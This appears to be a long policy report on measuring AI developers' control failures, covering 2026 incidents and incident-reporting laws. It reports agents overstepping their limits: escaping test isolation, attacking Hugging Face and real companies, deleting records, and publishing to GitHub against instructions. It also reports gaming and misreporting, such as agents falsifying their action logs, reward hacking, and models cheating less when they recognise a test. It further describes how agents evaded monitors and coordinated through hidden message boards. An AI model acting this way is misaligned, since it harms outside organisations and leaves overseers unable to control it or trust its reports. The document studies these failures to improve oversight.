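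Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) reports that this safeguard failed in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It was at least the second independent incident of this kind at Anthropic. Redwood Research's review of a similar case at OpenAI (2026) reports that the 8% figure also applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reports that graders had access to the reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, which OpenAI discovered by building an automated detector and running it on past training.

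The percentage of episodes with exposed reasoning meets most of HSE's criteria for an indicator. The desired outcome is clear, software can detect failures, and the total number of episodes provides a denominator. A company that keeps its training records can also calculate the percentage for models it trained before it began measuring this, which Buncefield's managers could not do for their sticking gauge because they had no such records.

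These faults are harder to classify as test failures or failures in use, because a deliberate search revealed them but the models had already learned from the affected episodes. Correcting the grader does not reverse that training, so the nearest equivalent to replacing an alarm that fails a test is to return to an earlier copy of the model. Anthropic did this in February 2026, discarding three days of training, after it saw signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to a "reviewer" that nobody had mentioned.

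The severity of exposed reasoning is also uncertain. Redwood Research thinks the exposure in Mythos Preview significantly reduces confidence that the model's written reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. OpenAI presented evidence that the exposure in its models had not made their reasoning harder to monitor. A developer should record which models were affected along with the rate, so that it can reassess how much the failures matter.

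### Tests of filters and monitors

Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the filters that prevent Claude from helping with biological weapons. In 2026 it compared their best attacks with those of an automated system. Across eight questions and three generations of the filter, the automated system beat the best human attack in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The automated system took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the outsiders.

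These results show which attacker was stronger, but they don't measure how often the filters fail. Counts of successful attacks are also hard to compare over time. If Anthropic had replaced the human attackers with the automated system, the filters could have seemed to get worse when only the test had become harder. A developer could keep running an old version of its automated attacker to measure the trend, and use the newest version to find current weaknesses.

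Monitors of internal agents need testing for missed problems, which make the company look safer than it is. Mowshowitz reports that the first stage of Anthropic's monitoring performs well. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine problems. The company needs a filter like this because its researchers review only about 50 agent records a week by hand. If all 50 were false alarms, removing the second stage would raise the number to over 9,000 a week.

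The number of problems that reach the researchers is therefore an unreliable measure of how often agents misbehave. If the filter loses 60% of genuine problems, four confirmed cases suggest there were about ten. The company could estimate the miss rate by regularly planting records of known misbehaviour and counting how many reach a researcher. Planted cases will tend to resemble problems that the company already knows about, so outside testers are useful too. A METR staff member who tested the monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic had already identified.

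Developers may also need to test whether a check that never finds problems is able to detect them. Anthropic checked a sample of its training data and scoring for conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later check also found nothing. These results could mean that there was nothing to find, in which case stopping saved effort for more productive checks, or that the checks could not recognise conflicts. Planting a few obvious conflicts would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

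### Testing the control or testing the model

Many of the test results that AI developers publish reveal little about how well their controls work. For example, the evaluations in which Claude models reached real systems were meant to measure the models' hacking ability. According to Anthropic's account of those incidents (2026), the models still had their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that the company normally uses to prevent misuse. If a model writes a working attack under these conditions, the company learns what the filters would have to stop, but not whether they would stop it.

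| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A hacking evaluation with the misuse filters switched off | The model's ability and its willingness to attack |
| Simulated security tests of a model trained to cheat | The model's behaviour after faulty training |
| An automated attack on the bioweapon filters used in Anthropic's products | The filters |
| An outside tester's search for weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents | The monitoring |
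| An attempt by a model, on instructions, to escape from its test environment | The isolation, to the extent of the model's ability |

Only the last three can supply test failures for an indicator of the developer's controls. The first two describe the hazard, like a measurement of how easily a liquid ignites. Their results help the developer decide how strong the controls need to be, and the developer should report them beside the failure counts.

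Safety training is itself a control, so a test with the filters off partly measures whether the training worked. But the result also depends on the model's abilities, the instructions it receives and how realistic the test seems. A more capable model might complete more attacks even if its safety training is just as good. The results can still help to compare training methods when everything else is held constant, as in Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments.

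Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI researchers found an increase in "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the scenario in front of the model. They warn that a model may do this without showing it legibly in its chain of thought. Mowshowitz describes another model that Anthropic trained to cheat, which cheated significantly less on an impossible coding task when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating. A low rate of cheating in that test would have been a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

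A model's ability to recognize a test is less of a problem when testing a filter, because the attacker is supposed to attack and does not need to believe the situation is real. However, a model that recognizes the test might not try its hardest to attack the controls. A developer can also use human attackers and compare how many weaknesses the humans and the model find.

A single evaluation can measure both the model and a control if the developer records the results separately. For example, an evaluation run without misuse filters can still measure how well the test environment is isolated. When Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations, it found no model that had broken through the boundary of its test environment to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to the compromise of an outside system.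 Each of these misconfigurations is an intermediate failure of isolation, regardless of how well the model performed on its task.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators of models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The percentage of evaluations in which these checks are done would be an activity measure, and the percentage of checks that find a way to escape would be a test failure rate. During its own evaluations, Anthropic uses an automated classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. The company can easily count these interventions, just as a chemical plant can count its automatic shutdowns.

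## Control failures at AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Failures in use show how a control performs during ordinary work, beyond the problems that somebody thought to test. AI developers and their outside testers disclosed several such failures in 2026. Like medical case reports, which each describe one unusual patient, these accounts can show that a problem exists and how it develops, but not how common it is.

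In most of the cases, agents reached computers outside their tasks, often during tests of hacking ability. These tests run without the usual misuse filters, so they depend heavily on isolation.

### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI traced the break-in to much smaller failures during training in May.

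Many of OpenAI's agents had no direct access to the internet but could install software from an internal package server. They shared one login to this server, so it connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

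By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden access at around the same time, but the activity continued. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the alert to the test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

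The server broke down on 4 July under the agents' traffic. Responders then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and blocked the flaws they knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

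During the attack, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. Its staff connected the two events on 20 July, when credentials they had recovered matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI (2026) announced its role a day later.

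This is the clearest AI example so far of intermediate failures preceding a serious one. Agents first broke the isolation 46 days before they broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong three times in between. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's responders knew about the failures, unlike Buncefield's operations manager, but the company had no effective rule for what had to happen next.

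The case also differs from Buncefield because the earlier failures may have made the later ones more likely, whereas one stuck gauge does not make the next gauge more likely to stick. OpenAI reports that the agents that set up the July message board had trained while the earlier board was running and the route to the internet was open. Repairing the server could not undo any effect of that training.

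OpenAI has since added separate layers of network isolation and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations. Staff should now pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that assessment with hindsight. The pause rule may matter more than the improved monitoring, because on 27 June the test continued even though the alarm had worked.

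### What METR could check

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They were looking for a general way to fool the test's automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

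The attack was probably unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. METR believes OpenAI had never built such a check.

In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, always on a small scale. A developer that counts failures by reading transcripts therefore needs a second record that agents cannot alter.

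OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the failures in May. It also excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. METR did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, so the company is the only source for when staff noticed each warning and why they let the tests continue. The outside evidence is much stronger on what the agents did than on how the company responded.

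OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its judgements about wording, but it stands by its findings. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

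### Messages on public websites

In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also been exchanging messages on public websites. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes activity that began in May on DSEWiki, a German-language site about programming. The agents were doing timed searches in an environment meant to let them read the internet but not write to it. They made more than 15,000 edits and continued after the site's administrator began deleting their pages.

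*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' use of the wiki. Two days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported on further sites. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) drew on six independent investigations, put the number at more than ten, and said the behaviour did not amount to hacking.

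The harm was minor, but the failure is unusually easy to define. A connection meant only for reading should carry no edits, so counting edits could have revealed the problem long before there were thousands of them. The administrator saw the effects early but may not have known which company's agents were writing the strange pages being deleted.

The discovery also weakened confidence in OpenAI's earlier disclosures. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to the company that its agents' efforts to evade safeguards were more extensive than it had disclosed. He also objected to the company's reported restrictions on independent auditing. METR's account partly supports this objection, since OpenAI chose the dates in scope, but METR also praised the company for sharing more data than it had first offered.

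### A result posted on GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures by an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, which is also the goal of a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the model instead followed the contest's rules, which called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its test environment and then published the result.

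OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it and several built on the idea. In another case, the model got a credential past a scanner that was supposed to block it. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, wrote new tests based on the failures and built a monitor that reviews a whole session rather than one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low severity.

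Earlier models had given up on the GitHub step when they met the same restrictions. The weakness may well have existed then too. If so, the test environment's clean record partly reflected how easily those models gave up. Leveson's method is meant to catch such assumptions.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and reported no serious circumvention since restoring access to the model several weeks earlier. On the same day, its security staff were tracing the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents. The attack did not contradict the claim, which covered only limited internal use of one model, but a reader who applied the claim to OpenAI's agents in general would have been badly misled.

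### Four break-ins from one contractor's tests

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs led to break-ins at real organisations. All six took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

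In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

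Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its account. The earliest break-ins dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed anything.

A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The July review had missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

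The wider search is reassuring, but AI reviewers can share a model's mistakes. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 break-in because they accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live blocking monitors, however, reliably caught the behaviour.

The harm was also worse than the first account suggested. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to the later assessment, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

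Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, but it now thinks the models also acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. This is based partly on rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript. Stronger hints that the environment was real made little difference to its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A developer that classified failures by cause would have listed these incidents under isolation in July, and under both isolation and safety training a few weeks later.

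When Anthropic restarted the research model from similar points, the model usually continued attacking, so it may have stopped in the original run partly by luck. This illustrates HSE's point that chance often determines how much harm a failure does.

Anthropic acknowledged on 31 August that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has asked outside testers to add several more. Testers are to state in the instructions what the model may not access, instead of claiming that it has no access. They are also to monitor each run as it happens and confirm in advance that the task can be solved.

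### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a different kind of failure. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI deliberately gave agents internet access to see what they could achieve under realistic conditions, so isolation from the internet was not a control that could fail. However, AISI had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the connection, and nobody was monitoring the runs live.

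On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI found that agents had acted against real people or organisations 19 times, in ten of 122 runs of seven models. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on an alert human.

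Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are hard to compare directly because the runs were not independent. Some agents used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left behind. A failure by one company's model can also make it easier for another company's model to fail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

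The same events could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Anthropic's four incidents took place over seven runs, and OpenAI's single attack involved about 700 agents. Developers' counts are comparable only if they all use the same unit.

AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access and is introducing live monitoring. It is also checking that its tasks are solvable as intended, because a faulty prompt led some of the agents to treat their task as impossible within the rules.

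### Failures outside agent testing

Controls on publication can fail too. Digital Applied, a marketing blog and a weak source, reports two leaks at Anthropic in five days. On 26 March 2026 the company exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft about its unreleased Mythos model. On 31 March it leaked the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, in a misconfigured software package. The blog describes leaked documents and code, not model weights, but both leaks are clear failures of the control meant to keep anything from becoming public before somebody approves it.

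Other controls were absent where they should have been operating, such as the bioweapon filters on exchanges by Anthropic's contractors. Release testing can also miss a problem that users notice at once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering.

### Comparing the incidents

The table covers the incidents for which the organisation running the agents has published or confirmed an account. The fourth column gives the time from the first known failure until that organisation noticed it, and the fifth gives the time from that discovery until public disclosure.

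| Incident | Control that failed | First to notice | Time to detection | Further time to disclosure | Harm | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents reach the internet through the package server, 26 May | Isolation | An internal team | Almost none | At most 3 months | None known | None reported before July |
| OpenAI: agents take over the package server, 26 June | Isolation and access control | OpenAI's monitoring | 1 day to the alert; 9 days to recognising the takeover | At most 2 months | Server outage | Rebuilt server; no shared login for new work |
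| OpenAI: agents regain internet access on 8 July and attack Hugging Face | Isolation and monitoring | Hugging Face | 11 days | 2 days | Stolen credentials and private code | More layers of isolation; wider monitoring; rule on pausing |
| OpenAI: agents post on a German wiki, from May | Ban on writing to the internet | The wiki's administrator | Unknown | Weeks | Thousands of unwanted edits | General limits on research systems' internet access |
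| OpenAI: model publishes a result on GitHub, undated | Isolation | Unknown | Short | Unknown | Unauthorised publication | Paused access; monitoring of whole sessions |
| Anthropic: three break-ins, from April | Isolation at a contractor; safety training | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months | 6 days | Stolen credentials and data; deleted records | Checks before tests; live monitoring |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in, January | Isolation at a contractor | Anthropic | About 7 months | Unknown | Access to outside systems | Much wider search of transcripts |
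| AISI: actions against real people and organisations, from 25 July | Limits on agents' use of the internet; monitoring | AISI's security staff | 3 days | 7 days | None found | Restricted internet access; live monitoring |

### Open routes, impossible tasks and a shared contractor

Isolation failed in every case in the table except AISI's, but not always in the same way. At Irregular, somebody had left a route open, and a check before each test could have found it. At OpenAI, agents broke through by exploiting unknown flaws, so checking the settings would not have been enough. A developer needs to record these two kinds of failure separately, because a rise in the first points to careless setup, while a rise in the second may only mean that the models have improved.

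Many of the failures also followed tasks that agents could not complete, including the spreadsheet task in May, the hacking tests in July and some of AISI's runs. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to outside systems after failing to reach their intended targets. A broken task harms nobody and is easy to count before anything escapes. But it is far from sufficient to cause a failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and only about 1,200 used the message board. Some agents at AISI also misbehaved even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

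Irregular, a contractor, built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach writes that OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and AISI as separate from the Hugging Face attack. At least two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore had incidents involving the same contractor, and AISI's runs involved models from both.

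A mistake by a shared contractor can cause several barriers to fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure. If the contractor leaves the same route open for five clients, adding up their reports would count one mistake as five failures, and each client would see only its own part of the problem. The contractor is in the best position to keep the full count, provided that it is required to tell every client when a test environment fails for one of them.

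Anthropic's January break-in shows how such a count might have helped. It happened about three months before the next known break-in, and both involved the same contractor's environments and the same kind of mistake. If anyone had noticed it at the time and checked the other environments, the three later incidents might not have happened.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face found the intrusion on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and the wiki's administrator was deleting pages months before the public learned where they came from. In Anthropic's cases, the affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could not have relied on outsiders instead of monitoring. However, the public software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package, which limited the harm without Anthropic's knowledge.

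Anthropic found its own incidents only because it searched for them two days after OpenAI's announcement, so the delay before detection depended partly on when another company had an accident. The Office of Rep. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism may be too harsh, since Anthropic was already expanding its monitoring, but its existing checks had missed the January break-in for months.

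The three disclosures with the clearest dates are OpenAI's on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's on its first three incidents, and AISI's. In each case, the public learned of the problem within about a week of the organisation discovering it. Detection usually took longer than disclosure, and for Anthropic's incidents it took months. On this evidence, faster detection would have helped more than faster publication. OpenAI's earlier failures are the exception, because staff noticed them quickly but did too little in response.

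The average of these delays is probably too low, because the known cases leave out the failures that take longest to discover. For example, a failure from June 2026 that takes a year to discover cannot appear in any account written in 2026.

### The cases that nobody disclosed

The table includes two developers and one government tester. The absence of Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers is very weak evidence about their controls, because a company appears only if it finds and discloses a failure or if someone else exposes one.

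OpenAI had little choice but to disclose the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. Outside researchers exposed the messages on public websites. Anthropic could probably have kept its first three incidents secret, since the affected organisations had not noticed them. As with near-miss reports, companies with better safety cultures may disclose more cases without having more failures.

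Search effort matters just as much. Before 23 July, Anthropic's record contained no break-ins of this kind. Two days of searching uncovered three, and a fourth was found by chance a few weeks later. The controls in those old tests had not changed in the meantime. The known cases also come mostly from hacking tests, partly because those tests are risky and partly because the companies looked there first. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts went well beyond hacking tests, but no other developer has described a search on that scale.

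## What incident reporting laws and outside audits would reveal

Outsiders learn about control failures at AI developers mostly when a company chooses to publish them or when someone catches its agents misbehaving. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to report some incidents to a public authority. Legislators wrote these laws with catastrophes in mind, so the reports can supply a lagging indicator only if developers must also report incidents much less severe than a catastrophe.

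Two hypothetical cases can test where the duty to report begins. In the first, an agent taking a hacking test gets onto the internet, and staff end the session within minutes, before the agent enters anyone else's system. In the second, a faulty update switches off the filter that blocks help with biological weapons. Engineers restore the filter a day later and find no sign of misuse. HSE would count both as failures, because in each case a significant control did not deliver its intended outcome.

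### California's critical safety incidents

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents", which the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits to four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
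- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

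The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

Three of the four categories require harm. If someone stole a model's weights, the company would have nothing to report until the theft led to death or injury. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added the condition about death or injury. Without it, the law would have covered unauthorized access to model weights, a kind of failure that a company could plausibly count many times a year.

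The deception category comes closest to covering an intermediate failure. An escaped agent that used an open route would not qualify, because it deceived nobody. If the agent had altered its records to hide the route, the company would have to judge whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Because the company stopped the agent within minutes, it could easily decide that the episode did not. The law clearly does not cover the missing filter, since no model deceived anyone and no harm followed.

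Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke before METR reported that some of the agents had falsified records of their actions, although the falsifications were small and might not have changed his answer. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's governor had earlier vetoed a broader bill, and that Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, thinks settling for the narrower law was a mistake.

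OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address the kind of harm that Hugging Face suffered. But the proposal would require monitoring rather than reporting, and because it focuses on other companies, it might not cover an agent that only defeats its own developer's controls, as OpenAI's agents did in May.

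### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so New York's law treats the escaped agent and the missing filter the same way California's does.

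The deadline is also stricter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer cannot delay the report by leaving its investigation unfinished. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The act's original list of reportable incidents was much broader. According to the National Law Review, it included unauthorised access to model weights and a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". The final version leaves out the second category, which could have covered both hypothetical cases, depending on what counted as critical.

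The act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can consider additional reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. The office could still try to use this power to require counts of control failures, but developers would probably reply that the legislature took control failures out on purpose.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

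- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents concerns a separate duty on providers of high-risk AI systems.

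Most of the detail on reporting incidents that involve general-purpose models is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. A company that follows the code has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

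The code counts cyberattacks and the "exfiltration" of model weights as cybersecurity breaches. Its glossary defines exfiltration to include unauthorised access to the weights as well as their transfer. A company might therefore have to report a serious breach in which an intruder gained access to the weights but harmed nobody. It would not have to report that breach to California or New York.

The agent's escape would probably not be reportable in the EU, because the agent did not enter anyone else's system. If it had broken into another company's server, the five-day reporting deadline would probably have applied. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so on this reading it would have had until 25 July to report the attack. The missing filter would have been reportable only if serious harm had followed.

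Unlike the two state laws, the code has a term for such cases, "near miss", which it defines as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". But a company needs to report near misses only when its monitoring of a released model reveals a pattern that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident. Under a similar rule, the operator of Buncefield would not have had to report the sticking gauge until after the explosion.

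The AI Office would also receive near-miss data mainly from companies that had already had a serious incident. Like the refinery investigations, these reports would leave out companies that had the same near misses but no serious incident.

| Law | Deadline | Escaped agent | Missing filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if it deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if a catastrophe followed |
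| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | Only if it caused a serious breach or other serious harm | Only if serious harm followed |

All of these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so they do little to speed up detection. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in. Even if the break-in had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would not have started until August.

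### What the authorities will publish

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published a summary of the reports it has received so far. SB 53 requires Cal OES to produce annual summaries starting 1 January 2027, and New York's first summary is due a year later. Both states' summaries must be anonymised and aggregated.

These summaries will be of little use for checking a culture score. If California reported four incidents among five developers, readers could not tell whether one company had all four or four companies had one each. California's reporting form also has fields only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It has no field for the number of tests or agent sessions the company ran, so nobody could calculate an incident rate.

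SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The summary could mention the escaped agent if the company's assessment discussed it. The law does not require a list of failures, but the state could collect one through the same confidential channel.

SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and prohibits them from making materially misleading statements about whether they do. If the company committed in its framework to running the filter, it could be fined for failing to do so, but the law doesn't require it to report such lapses.

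The outside record will be slightly better on culture. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who manage catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations, and to share these reports with directors and officers every quarter. The state's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports these staff make under the law. The EU's code lists example signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These survey results are close to the leading indicator in a leading-lagging pair, but companies can choose other signs, and the near-miss data that might be compared with the results reaches the AI Office only after a serious incident.

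*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) predates all of these laws and proposed broader reporting. It suggested that developers report near misses to governments, independent experts and one another, and disclose cases where their internal procedures were ineffective or not adopted. The escaped agent would qualify as a near miss, and the missing filter would probably qualify on both grounds.

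### What auditors could count

Reporting laws rely on the company to notice a failure and decide that it must be reported. An auditor could find failures that the company missed or dismissed, but only with access to the records that would show them.

Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the first American law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). How much an auditor can count depends on the audit's scope. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its published policy could find the missing filter if the policy mentioned it, but the escaped agent might go unnoticed again if the policy said little about isolating tests. An auditor who could search the logs of test runs might find both.

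California legislators debated two bills on AI auditing in 2025. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify the safety of AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some legal protection. A certifier could require failure counts before approving a model. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state, which would help outsiders judge who counted the failures.

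Six technology companies also made voluntary commitments in September 2026, when they signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). A company could satisfy such a commitment with an auditor who checks that the right controls exist but not whether they work.

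Anthropic pledged the same month to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These evaluators might be the best placed to count intermediate failures. Unlike METR's investigators, who could examine only a period that OpenAI had chosen, they could follow failures as they happened, see how quickly staff responded, and check whether the same fault came back. How much they find will depend largely on whether they can search the company's records themselves or see only what staff show them.

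The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws also want companies to negotiate a joint pact on the pace of AI development, which third parties would verify. KTVU reports that they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, but don't see the pact as a replacement for legislation.

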